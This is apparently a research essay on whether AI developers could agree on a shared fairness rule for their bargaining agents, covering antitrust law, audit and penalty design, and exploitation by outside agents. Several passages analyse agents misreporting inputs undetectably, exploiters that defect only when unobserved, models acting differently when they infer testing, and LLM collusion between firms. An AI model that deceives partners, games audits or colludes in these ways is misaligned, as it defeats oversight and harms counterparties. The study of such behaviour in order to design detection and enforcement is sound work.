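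Sellers don't break these laws merely by using the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court found no unlawful restraint in the licences themselves when Las Vegas hotels had licensed the same pricing program. The licences didn't pool the hotels' confidential data or require them to accept the recommended prices. A shared bargaining rule would look worse in one respect, because the developers would have agreed in writing that their agents should behave alike.

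Using competitors' data adds to the risk. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using rival landlords' current private data to set rents. A bargaining module that stored the costs and limits of every seller it served would raise a similar concern. A module that used only the two parties' figures and then deleted them would be easier to defend.

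California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers common pricing algorithms, meaning any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law bans using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the terms the method recommends. A developer that refused to let its agents deal with anyone who rejected the standard could therefore be taking a serious legal risk.

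Sellers can also become involved in an agreement they never negotiated, as the European case *Eturas* (2016) shows. A travel booking system told agencies that it would cap online discounts at 3 per cent. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. Owners who knew that their rivals' agents all followed the same pricing rule might face similar questions.

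Developers would say that their aim is to prevent conflict, not to raise prices. US courts may not accept that as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition over fees would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Article 101(3) is more flexible, allowing restrictions that produce real benefits if consumers get a fair share, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Developers would find it hard to show that a common price rule for tents was indispensable for preventing catastrophic conflict.

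### Designs that carry less legal risk

Both legal systems allow some technical standards. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can get access on fair terms. But the guidelines treat standard contract terms that directly influence customers' prices as a serious restriction, so letting anyone help write a pricing formula wouldn't make it safe.

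US law makes a similar distinction. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge a standards body's work by its overall effect on competition, and it limits damages if the body has notified the authorities. The protection doesn't cover participating companies or agreements that set prices. Developers that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan.

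Voluntary use lowers the legal risk but weakens the standard. If each owner can switch the rule off, agents need a way to signal whether it is on before they start bargaining, which they could do through the agent card. The owners could then accept or decline the rule for each encounter, and a seller who preferred to undercut its rivals could leave it off.

Limiting the agreement to the highest-stakes encounters, as Clifton suggests, probably does the most to reduce the danger to competition. A rule for dividing emergency electricity between two data centres, or for settling a dangerous standoff between two states' systems, does not have to set the price of anything the developers or their customers sell. The agreement could leave out ordinary sales, where that danger is greatest.

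## Whether developers who sign would keep to the rule

A standard for dividing gains would probably have to be voluntary, so signatories need a reason to follow it after signing. Torges thinks the agreement itself gives them one because it solves a coordination game, in which a player that departs from the agreed outcome hurts itself as well as its partner. Such agreements generally enforce themselves, and he expects them to need very little policing.

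In the project example, suppose the developers have agreed on the Nash rule but A's agent asks for its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 5.81. If B's agent insists on its Nash share, the talks fail and A's owner gets nothing instead of 5.

### Where self-enforcement fails

B's agent might not insist on the agreed solution. In most negotiations, it can hear A's demand for 5.81 and then choose between 3.49 and nothing. If it accepts 3.49, A's developer has gained 0.81 by breaking the agreement and will probably break it again.

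A's agent could also apply the formula correctly to false inputs, for instance by exaggerating its owner's willingness to take risks. B's agent would apply the same formula to the same false inputs, so the talks would succeed and nobody would have reason to suspect a lie.

This makes the developers' position partly a coordination game and partly a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the two kinds of game have very different properties, and Torges relies on that distinction when he calls the agreement self-enforcing. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states rarely face only one of them, because they first have to bargain over the terms of a treaty and then have to enforce it. He allows that a few agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, may largely enforce themselves,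 but says that in most cases the parties know they will be tempted to renege and set up ways to monitor one another. A shared rule for agents fits this pattern, because the choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky is a coordination problem but honest reporting is not.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a signatory earns 50 in each round of dealings if it is honest and 60 if it secretly misreports its inputs. Its discount factor is 0.95, meaning that it values a payoff in the next round at 95 per cent of the same payoff now. Permanent honesty is then worth

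50 + 0.95 × 50 + 0.95² × 50 + … = 50 / (1 − 0.95) = 1,000.

Let *p* be the chance that others detect the cheating in any given round, and suppose the cheat keeps its 60 for that round. If detection ends all later gains, the value of cheating, *C*, is 60 now plus the discounted value of carrying on if nobody notices:

*C* = 60 + 0.95 × (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Cheating and honesty are equally good when *C* is 1,000. The equation is then 1,000 = 1,010 − 950*p*, so *p* = 10/950, or about 1.05 per cent. Cheating is better only if the chance of detection is lower than that.

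Now suppose that detection merely cuts later payoffs to 45 a round, perhaps because partners become more cautious. A detected cheat can still look forward to 45 / 0.05 = 900, so

*C* = 60 + 0.95 × [(1 − *p*) × *C* + *p* × 900].

With *C* at 1,000, the equation becomes 1,000 = 1,010 − 95*p*, and the threshold rises to 10/95, or about 10.5 per cent. In both cases the threshold is the extra gain from one round of cheating, divided by 0.95 times the later loss from detection. The formula also applies to temporary penalties.

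| What follows detection | Later loss | Chance of detection needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| No gains ever again | 1,000 | 1.05% |
| No gains for 10 rounds | 401 | 2.6% |
| 45 a round for good | 100 | 10.5% |
| 45 a round for 10 rounds | 40 | 26% |
| 45 a round for 2 rounds | 9.75 | Even certain detection is not enough |

If an audit of a round exposes a false report 80 per cent of the time, auditors would have to check about 1.3 per cent of rounds when the penalty is permanent exclusion and about 13 per cent when it is a permanent cut to 45. They would have to choose the rounds at random, since a developer that could predict an audit would report honestly only in that round.

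Severe penalties therefore reduce the auditing needed, but they make mistakes more harmful. Suppose auditors wrongly convict an honest signatory in 1 per cent of rounds. If a conviction ends all gains, the value of honest membership falls from 1,000 to 840. If it cuts payoffs to 45, the value falls only to 984. False convictions also weaken deterrence, because an honest developer has less to lose. The required chance of detecting a real cheat rises to about 2.3 per cent in the first case and 13.5 per cent in the second. Unless auditors can keep their error rate well below 1 per cent, a moderate penalty with frequent audits looks better than expulsion with rare ones.

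Small lies are a harder problem. If a lie earns 1 extra per round instead of 10, the thresholds fall to a tenth. But distinguishing a distortion a tenth as large from ordinary noise takes roughly a hundred times as many observations. Auditors who look only for suspicious patterns in an agent's deals could miss small lies that still benefit the agent. They would do better to compare individual reports with invoices, usage logs and signed offers.

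These thresholds also depend on how much developers care about the future. Torges acknowledges in a footnote that new leadership could change how much a company values an old agreement, and that a company might renege when it has to bear the costs of carrying the agreement out. If new managers had a discount factor of 0.5, losing all later gains would deter them only if the chance of detection were at least 20 per cent, and a cut to 45 would not deter them at any chance of detection.

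Longer horizons make honesty easier to enforce, but Fearon shows that they also encourage parties to hold out for better terms. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold under permanent exclusion falls to 0.2 per cent. But suppose a developer thinks that refusing to deal for a while would win it a rule worth 52 a round instead of 50. At 0.95, it would lose more by missing even one round than it would gain from the better rule, whereas at 0.99 it could refuse for three rounds and still gain overall.

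A new release is a natural time for developers to try this, as in the earlier example where B's developer could recover its losses after six further releases. The agreement could keep the old rule in force until every signatory accepts a new one, and treat any refusal to deal before then as a breach.

### When agents punish one another

Clifton proposes addressing cheating by building enforcement into the agents. Developers would agree on a welfare function and allow their agents to punish a partner that departs from it. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) built agents of this kind that continue to learn after release. They call the method learning tit-for-tat.

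Such an agent has to judge a partner whose behaviour is still changing and partly random. It therefore compares how well two explanations fit the partner's recent moves. One is that the partner is learning to maximise the two players' total reward, and the other allows any kind of behaviour. If the cooperative explanation fits clearly worse, the agent spends the next 20 moves trying to minimise the partner's reward. It also announces that it is punishing, so that the partner doesn't mistake the punishment for a new defection and retaliate.

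Clifton and Riché tested these agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. They also built an exploiter that simulates the test and defects only when it expects to escape detection. The table shows average payoffs over 4,000 moves, with the testing agent's payoff first. An agent using a strict test punishes on weak evidence, while one using a lenient test requires strong evidence. The exploiter in the last column assumes that the test is lenient.

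| Testing agent | Honest partner with the same test | Exploiter expecting a lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Intermediate | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| Lenient | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Strict tests hurt the exploiter badly, but honest pairs also lost something to mistaken punishment. The differences between the honest pairs are uncertain because the standard errors are up to 0.1. Clifton and Riché also treated the choice of settings as a game. In its only equilibrium, one developer chose the lenient test 88 per cent of the time and the strict one otherwise, while the other developer's agent was honest 88 per cent of the time and exploitative otherwise. Given more time, every pairing settled into cooperation, so the exploiter's gains were temporary.

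Another of their results suggests that a licence to punish can be abused. When a strict agent met an honest but lenient one, the strict agent averaged −0.98 and the lenient one −1.38, compared with −1.11 each for two lenient agents. In this game, a player that punishes a cooperator collects the defector's payoff, so a developer could gain by making its agent quick to punish. The agreement should set the standard of evidence and the length of the punishment, and any fine should exceed the victim's loss only if someone other than the victim decides guilt.

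The experiments don't address false reporting, because each agent knew the other's rewards. They also used the sum of the agents' rewards as the welfare function, rather than the Nash product. Standard reinforcement learning relies on splitting a long-run payoff into the current reward and future rewards, and Clifton and Riché note that the Nash product can't be split this way. Agents that enforce the Nash rule would therefore need new training methods.

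### Telling bad luck from cheating

An honest agent can look guilty because it follows another fairness rule, as in the modified Coin Game, or because of chance. In the project example, suppose A's agent privately rolls the die that selects Plan 3 on a six, and B's agent sees only which plan A announces. Over 60 projects, a fair die produces about 10 sixes. If A claims 15, B has reason to be suspicious, but an honest agent would roll at least 15 about one time in fifteen.

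*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, in which players agree on probabilities but observe only the results. Players cooperate until the evidence against a partner is strong enough, then punish it permanently. In one version, the player keeps a running measure of the evidence, which limits the chance of ever punishing an honest partner, but this version covers only partners that cheat at a steady rate. Another version tests each block of rounds separately. It can deter any pattern of cheating, but it does not limit the overall chance of punishing an honest partner.

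For lotteries, developers can avoid the choice by having both agents use a public source of random numbers. They would still need statistical tests for reports that nobody can check directly. Capitaine and colleagues compare their approach to anti-doping rules, under which officials track an athlete's blood values over years and impose sanctions once natural variation becomes an unlikely explanation.

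### Audits, certificates, exclusion and fines

Developers could instead leave enforcement to an outside body. An experiment on collusion suggests that writing the rule into an agent's instructions may achieve little on its own. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run competing firms that chose how much of several goods to produce. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. A written ban did not reliably reduce it. In a third version, a program looked for evidence of collusion in public market data and imposed sanctions from a published list, and severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs. Each version had 90 runs, some of them between models from different companies. However, monitoring was easier in this experiment than auditing bargaining inputs would be, because output and prices were public.

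Certification and audits raise the chance of detection at different stages. A certifier tests an agent before release and can establish whether it selects the Nash deal in sample problems. The certificate gives little assurance about the figures an owner will later enter, and it in effect lapses when the developer changes the model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite evidence that models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. Audits of real deals avoid that problem and can expose false inputs, but they require access to private records. A sensible scheme would use certificates to keep out agents that don't contain the rule and random audits to catch owners who enter false figures.

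Exclusion and fines affect how much a developer loses if it is caught. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes sanctions that become harsher when violations are repeated or better proven, starting with lower scores, then the loss of tools, and finally exclusion from the network. Gradual escalation suits a system with false alarms because a single mistaken finding does little harm to an honest developer. The platform would have to identify each agent's owner, or an excluded developer could return with a new agent.

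Excluding a violator also harms the partners who lose profitable trade with it, so they have a reason to forgive. A platform that learns of violations from other users depends on their honesty. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyses a game in which an agent can give up *c* to provide a stranger with a benefit *b*, and recipients publicly report what donors did. Truthful reports can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*. False reports would weaken cooperation if a signatory could use them to get a rival expelled, so the platform would need evidence as well as complaints. Expelling a developer for proven lying is probably easier to defend under competition law than expelling one for refusing to adopt the rule.

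A fine can compensate the victim and lets profitable dealings continue. In the repeated example, if a fine were the only penalty, it would have to be at least 10/*p* to deter cheating, where *p* is the chance of detection. With a 2 per cent chance, that is 500, or ten rounds of honest earnings. American courts might not enforce such a fine, because they reject agreed damages that are unreasonably large. If more frequent audits raised the chance of detection to 20 per cent, a fine of 50 would be enough.

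Experiments with language models give some support to contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player is tempted to exploit the others. Without enforcement, the models consistently defected. The most effective mechanisms were contracts that attached payments to particular actions and mediators that could act for any player who delegated its decision. Cooperation based on repeated play deteriorated sharply when the co-players varied. Agents in an open market will meet many different partners, so this counts against relying on retaliation alone. But the contracts in these games applied to actions that everyone could see, so a contract against false reports would still need an auditor.

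### Steering which agents developers release

A platform can also change what developers gain by choosing one agent over another. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) treat this choice as a game, as Clifton does, and ask how a mediator could improve the outcome.

One of their invented examples shows an agreement that would not enforce itself. Two owners each choose a strong or a cheap model for a contract negotiation, and the second can add a tool that checks market prices. With two strong models and no tool, they get 3.91 and 4.23. But the first owner could get 4.84 by switching to a cheap model, and the second could get 5.04 by switching to a cheap model with the tool. Both end up choosing cheap models, the second adds the tool, and they get 3.90 each. If the platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models but get 4.62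 and 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves the second owner slightly worse off.

A mediator can sometimes keep developers to a convention by promising a payment it never has to make. In another example, two owners get 5 and 3 if their agents both use ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both use a structured format, and −2 each if the formats differ. The mediator promises 8 to any owner who uses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Each owner then does best to use ordinary language whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator pays nothing. A standards body could similarly promise to compensate a signatory whose agent applies the shared rule and loses a deal because its partner doesn't. The promise would work only if developers believed the body had the money.

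Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from negotiations among 13 language models, in which two agents took turns making offers. They averaged each pair's payoffs across many kinds of market and asked which models two self-interested owners would choose. In the only equilibrium, the first owner chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with payoffs of about 0.047 and 0.026.

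When the platform allowed only selected Gemini models, total welfare rose by about 11 per cent. Madmon and Tennenholtz had to exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash, because if it remained available there was another equilibrium in which both owners chose it and total welfare was lower than with no restriction. A platform that limited its customers to one company's models, without excluding any of them, could therefore have left those customers worse off.

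Vouchers did better. The platform drew a pair of models at random, using odds chosen in advance, and recommended one to each owner. For some recommendations it offered vouchers, payable only if both owners complied. It set the odds and vouchers so that neither owner could expect to gain by choosing a different model. This raised total welfare by about 30 per cent, or about 20 per cent after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

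These figures are a demonstration rather than a forecast, since the models are several generations old and a platform would have to collect new data whenever developers released new models. The mediator also chose among agents but didn't choose a fairness rule, so the results don't show how much a common rule would add or whether developers would follow it.

A platform could still use vouchers to support a shared rule by giving a credit to signatories in good standing. In the repeated example, suppose the credit is worth 5 a round and a developer caught cheating loses it permanently, as well as having its other payoffs cut to 45. A developer that cheats undetected would still collect the credit, so the gain from lying would remain 10 a round. But the later loss from detection would double to 200, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 10.5 to about 5.3 per cent.

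## Agents built outside the agreement

Audits and fines apply only to developers that have signed. Other developers will release agents too, and signatories' agents will have to bargain with them. If the shared rule is public, an outside developer can work out the most that signatories' agents will concede, practise against copies of them and design its agent to ask for exactly that much. Signatories can't easily do the same, because an outside developer doesn't have to publish anything.

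What the outside developer gains depends on how signatories' agents treat a partner that won't give way. If they always insist on the share the rule gives them, an outside agent can get no more than its own fair share by being stubborn, though it may still try to raise that share by inflating a threat. If signatories' agents yield to a firm partner, the outside agent can ask for nearly everything. The flexible agents that Stastny and colleagues built had this weakness, because they ended up using whichever rule a rigid partner preferred.

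### Insisting or yielding

In the cluster example with fallback payoffs of zero, suppose that signatories' agents ask for 50 of the 100 hours, and that one in five of their partners is an outside agent that always demands 60. A signatory's agent that insists on 50 gets nothing when it meets an outside agent, so it averages 0.8 × 50 = 40 hours. If it accepts the remaining 40 hours in those cases instead, it averages 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48.

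Each signatory is therefore tempted to yield, whatever the others do. But if they all yield, an outside agent gets 60 hours from every signatory, while signatories get only 50 from one another. The first developer to leave the agreement gains 10 hours per deal, and others have reason to follow. Developers stop gaining by leaving only when outside agents meet each other too often, because two agents that both demand 60 get nothing. In this example, that happens when outside agents make up 20 per cent of the market, and both kinds of agent then average 48 hours per deal. If outside agents demand 80 instead, developers gain by leaving until outside agents make up 60 per cent of the market, and everyone then averages 32.

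Not every signatory has to insist to prevent this. A demand for 60 beats a demand for 50 only if more than five sixths of signatories yield to it, and a demand for 80 only if more than five eighths do. Even a demand for 99 requires slightly more than half to yield. So if at least half of signatories insist, no fixed demand above 50 is worth making.

The protection is a public good that covers every signatory, but only those that insist take a loss to secure it. Suppose signatories insist and the outside agents give way after one release. Compared with a market in which all signatories yield and average 48 hours per deal, those that insisted lose 8 hours per deal in the first release and gain 2 in each later one, so they need four more releases to break even. A signatory that quietly yielded while the others insisted gets the same gain without the loss. The agreement should therefore require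 signatories to insist and have auditors check that they do, or too few may do it.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

A signatory can also refuse unfair offers at random. If a fair deal would give each side 50 and an outside agent demands 60, accepting with a probability below 5/6 leaves the outside agent with less than 50 on average, since 60 × 5/6 = 50. At 80 per cent, for example, the outside agent expects 48 and the signatory 32. If one partner in five is an outside agent, the signatory averages 46.4 across all its deals, compared with 48 if it always yields and 40 if it always insists on the fair deal.

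The larger the demand, the more often the agent has to refuse. The table shows the limit for each demand and how many of the 100 hours each side can expect at that limit.

| Outside agent's demand | Accept less often than | Outside agent expects | Signatory expects | Hours lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 80 | 63% | 50 | 13 | 38 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 | 44 |

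This method grew out of a principle that Yudkowsky (2013) proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which is that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first should get 11. If the first agent accepted 11, others would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second agent, because the second agent then gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to equal payoffs.

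A commenter suggested giving each agent what the other considers fair for it, which here means 11 for the first and 12 for the second. In the project example, if A follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B follows the Nash rule, A would get 5 and B 3.49 instead of nothing. Another commenter objected that this lets an agent hurt its partner without losing anything itself. If A declared that B deserved only 1, B would get 1 and A would still get 5. A's payoff therefore has to fall at least slightly as the amount it says B deserves falls.

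A 2017 series of posts on cooperative oracles gave a formal version. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the procedure picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from those that all players accept. Such an outcome exists if each player has an acceptable response to whatever the others do and these responses meet a continuity condition. In one example, two players would get 1 each from full cooperation and 0 from none, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1 as long as the other's payoff falls short of 0.8 by at least a tenth as much. They cooperate 77 per cent of the time and get 0.77 each, so they lose less than a quarter of the possible gain to their self-serving ideas of fairness.

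Random refusal doesn't remove the public-good problem. In a comment on his own post, Yudkowsky points out that a few agents that accept exploitative terms can tempt everyone to skew their demands, unless the rest respond harshly enough. To deter a demand for 60, signatories have to accept it less than 83 per cent of the time. If a fifth of them always yield, the others have to stay below 79 per cent, and if half always yield, below 67 per cent.

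### What random refusal costs

Refusals have to be final, so the deals they prevent are really lost. If an outside agent could ask for 60, be refused and then settle for 50, it would average 58 against an agent that accepts the higher demand 80 per cent of the time. It would also average 58 if it could predict the random draw, because it could ask for 60 only when that would be accepted. The responding agent should therefore draw its random number after the outside agent has made a final demand.

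An outside agent might also take the same demand to another signatory. If each of two attempts has a five-sixths chance of success, the agent would get more than 58 hours on average. To remove the gain from a second attempt, signatories would have to accept the demand less than 59 per cent of the time or tell one another about refusals. Yudkowsky similarly warns about a buyer who accepts half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price and then goes next door for the other half.

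The agent also has to know what the deal is worth to the other side. If the outside agent's owner could get 20 hours elsewhere, a fair split of the gains gives it 60. Demanding 70 would raise its gain over that alternative from 40 hours to 50, so the limit falls from 5/6 to 40/50, or 80 per cent.

Outside agents can exploit this need for information by lying. Suppose one claims that its utility is the square root of its hours, when every hour is worth the same to it. On the claimed scale, 60 hours are only about 10 per cent better than 50, so a signatory that believed the claim would accept a demand for 60 hours 91 per cent of the time. The outside agent would then average 54.6 hours. A signatory can protect itself by refusing more often than the formula requires, but it will lose more deals with honest partners. Random refusal is most practical when the parties are dividing money or hours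 and the standard treats every unit as equally valuable.

### Whether a published rule counts as moving first

In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this tempts agents to bind themselves before they have thought enough. In its example, one AI commits to punishing anyone who demands more than the Nash solution would give them, and another makes the same commitment based on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war. A shared rule would prevent this between signatories, but an outside agent may already have made its own commitment.

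DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes how such a race could unfold. Two agents, Alice and Bob, first go through a phase in which they can do three things:

- commit themselves credibly to limits on how they will bargain;
- open or close channels through which they would learn of the other's commitments;
- prepare, for instance by thinking longer or developing better ways to prove a commitment.

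This phase ends when Alice and Bob each know which program the other will use. The programs then exchange demands and state what they will do if the talks fail. Each program can react to the other, so Alice doesn't have to choose between a rigid demand and giving in. She could demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise accept no less than half.

With that program, Alice would take all 100 hours against a published rule that yields, but if the rule insists on 50, her proof would fail and her demand would drop to a level that Bob could accept. Both rules are equally predictable, so predictability exposes signatories to exploitation only if their rule contains a concession.

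DiGiovanni lists strong norms of impartiality in an auditable model specification as one kind of early, partial commitment. A standard that requires equal gains would be one such commitment. It protects signatories if outside developers learn about it in time, believe it and choose their agents' demands in response. An outside developer that expects signatories to yield with probability *b* gains by demanding 60 instead of 50 only if 60*b* is more than 50, so *b* has to exceed 83 per cent. If it would also lose 50 when talks fail, through a conflict for example, *b* has to exceed 91 per cent. If the rule were reliably enforced, such confidence would be hard to justify.

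But the outside developer may not respond this way. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy, or if the others choose their best response to it. An agent that follows this policy deliberately avoids adjusting to the other side, and the other side may do the same. He still expects extreme demands to be uncommon, because more kinds of agents will accept fair ones.

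In the 2026 model, an agent that wants to show that nobody can influence it may close its channel and refuse to learn others' commitments. The standard couldn't deter an outside agent that did this before the standard appeared. The model leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers, which are two of the main ways a standard could work. An outside developer whose agents keep losing deals can release a different agent, even if no agent ever changes its mind.

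A signatory's agent can end up worse off if it looks at its partner's program before choosing a demand, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”*. If Alice can tell that Bob looked first, she may infer that he intends to adjust to her demand, and program herself to ask for more. A promise to back down after a clash encourages high demands for the same reason, so a standard shouldn't include the clause "ask for half, but accept less if the partner is committed to more". Refusing at random avoids this problem if signatories accept rarely enough.

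A track record would make the standard more credible, but perhaps only in situations similar to those where signatories built that record. DiGiovanni notes that agents' past dealings may have involved much lower stakes, which makes it unclear what to infer from them about a dangerous encounter. An outside developer could believe that signatories will refuse a bad price for tents and still doubt that they would let a military standoff escalate. If the agreement covers only dangerous encounters, as Clifton suggests, signatories will have few chances to show that they will follow it.

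A published rule may also help with an objection that DiGiovanni raised to Yudkowsky's procedure in 2023. In his example, a misaligned AI called Clippy refuses to take part in a gradual retreat towards a compromise because its opponent, Friendly, might start with a higher demand once it knows that the procedure will prevent a costly conflict. Friendly could promise to make the same demand either way, but would struggle to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused. If Friendly's developer had already published the formula for its opening demand, and the agents agreed on the inputs, Clippy could calculate the demand for itself.

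### How large a minority the convention can survive

Evolutionary models treat the shared rule as a convention in a population whose members copy successful strategies. The results depend heavily on the starting mix of strategies. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports that populations with randomly chosen starting proportions settled on fair division about 62 per cent of the time.

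*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) uses a version of the demand game to show how the other outcomes persist. Players can demand 3, 5 or 7 units out of 10. If the total is scaled up to 100 hours, a population can settle into a state in which three sevenths of agents ask for 30, the rest ask for 70 and everyone averages 30. A lone signatory that asks for 50 does worse, averaging about 21, because it can reach a deal only with the agents that ask for 30.

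Signatories that entered this market would earn more than the modest agents only once they made up over 30 per cent of everyone's partners. While the agreement had few members, they would earn less, and they might leave before it grew. To prevent this, several large developers could start together, or signatories could seek each other out. If signatories made up 10 per cent of the market but had 30 per cent of their dealings with one another, they would earn about as much as the modest agents.

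An established convention can also collapse. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997), some agents are obstinate and make the same demand of everyone, while others adapt to their partner. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. When the amount is uncertain enough, adaptive agents survive alongside greedy, obstinate ones, and some deals fail. This gives signatories a reason to insist on a share of the gains rather than a fixed amount.

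Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated a similar model with 100 agents over 50,000 periods. Agents copied those that had earned more, except that 1 per cent of updates produced a random strategy. The equal split emerged quickly and held when there were no adaptive agents, but it repeatedly broke down when they were included.

In a population that splits everything equally, an agent that insists on half and one that would yield to a firm partner behave identically and earn the same, so yielding agents can multiply by chance. Ellingsen's analysis shows that the equal split is stable only while more than half of the agents insist on it, much as in the earlier calculation for signatories. In one of Dawid and Dermietzel's runs, after the yielding agents had spread, a few random changes produced agents that demanded everything. These agents did very well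 until they had driven out the yielding agents. After that they mostly met each other, and nearly every deal failed. The equal split took almost 10,000 periods to return.

This suggests that auditors shouldn't rely only on records of ordinary deals to tell whether signatories still insist. They should also test agents, without telling them, against simulated partners that won't move from 60 or 80.

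Agents earned more when they had better information about which strategies were succeeding. When all agents updated together every 50 periods, they averaged 0.30 out of a possible 0.50 if they could see the earnings of only five others, and 0.46 if they could see everyone's. With the fuller information, breakdowns were more frequent but ended much sooner. Developers could get a similar benefit by publishing how often their agents' deals fail and on what terms they succeed, if competition law allows it.

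*Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In its model, selfish agents compete with agents that dislike unequal outcomes, and pairs bargain repeatedly while learning what to expect from each other. Under a wide range of assumptions, the agents that dislike inequality take over even if they start as a tiny minority. All agents in the model learn from their partners, whereas an outside agent that always demands 60 does not. If outside developers let their agents adapt, an agreement could succeed with a smaller share of the market than the calculation with fixed demands implies.

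### Recognising signatories and updating the rule

Some models of fairness work only if agents can recognise each other's type. Torsell describes one by Kim and Lee in which a dislike of inequality spreads if players know their partners' types but may not spread if they are unsure of them. Signatories might therefore want to identify one another before they bargain.

Agents that always insist on 50 have little need to recognize fellow signatories, since an outside agent that asks for 50 can have it too. Recognition matters more if signatories want to be lenient with each other. If a fellow signatory asks for 52 because its estimates differ slightly, accepting is fairly safe, because an auditor can check the figures later and fine a cheat. Accepting 52 from an outside agent gives it a reason to ask for 52 every time. This leniency would also give outsiders a reason to pose as signatories,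 so signatories would need certificates that outsiders can't copy.

Signatories could go further and demand 60 from outside agents to push those agents' developers into joining. If a second group of developers did the same, every deal between the two groups would fail. If each group had half the market, both would average 25 instead of 50. The policy would also bring signatories closer to the coercion that California's law on pricing algorithms forbids.

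Even a milder form of separate treatment can become unequal. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) revisits a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young in which agents carry arbitrary tags and remember how each group has behaved. In some runs, one group came to make high demands of the other, which always made low ones, even though the groups initially differed only in their tags. If signatories yielded more readily to outsiders than to each other, they could likewise end up always asking for less. A better rule would give outsiders the same fair terms as signatories and reserve random refusal for those that demand more.

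Signatories will also need to update the standard as outside developers find weaknesses in it, but some updates would reward the outsiders. If signatories were expected to lower their share from 50 to 45 once enough partners insisted on 55, outside developers would have a reason to hold out for 55. Fixing how agents verify fallback payoffs or draw random numbers doesn't create this incentive.

In DiGiovanni's model, agents can make partial commitments early and choose a complete program later, which suggests how signatories could stay firm and still fix mistakes. They could commit at the outset to never letting an outside agent gain by demanding more than its fair share. They could leave the acceptance rates and membership tests to later versions, when they would know more about the agents they faced.

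## Limiting the damage when rules still conflict

Some negotiations will fail whatever rule developers adopt, and the agents may then harm each other. Suppose two agents each demand 60 of the 100 cluster hours and, when neither gives way, sabotage each other's systems. The damage to each owner is equivalent to losing 40 hours, so both end up at −40. If the agents had agreed beforehand that neither would get any hours or attack if their demands clashed, both would end up at 0, even if they still demanded 60.

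This agreement is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. It would have changed nothing if the demands had been compatible. Safe Pareto improvements are the main alternative to a shared rule. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers them unusually robust because neither agent has to accept the other's idea of a fair split.

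### Changing the delegates' instructions

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a dispute between two countries over a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both countries demand it with armies, they fight and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 1 each. A country without an army risks invasion if the other has one, so both commissions will raise armies.

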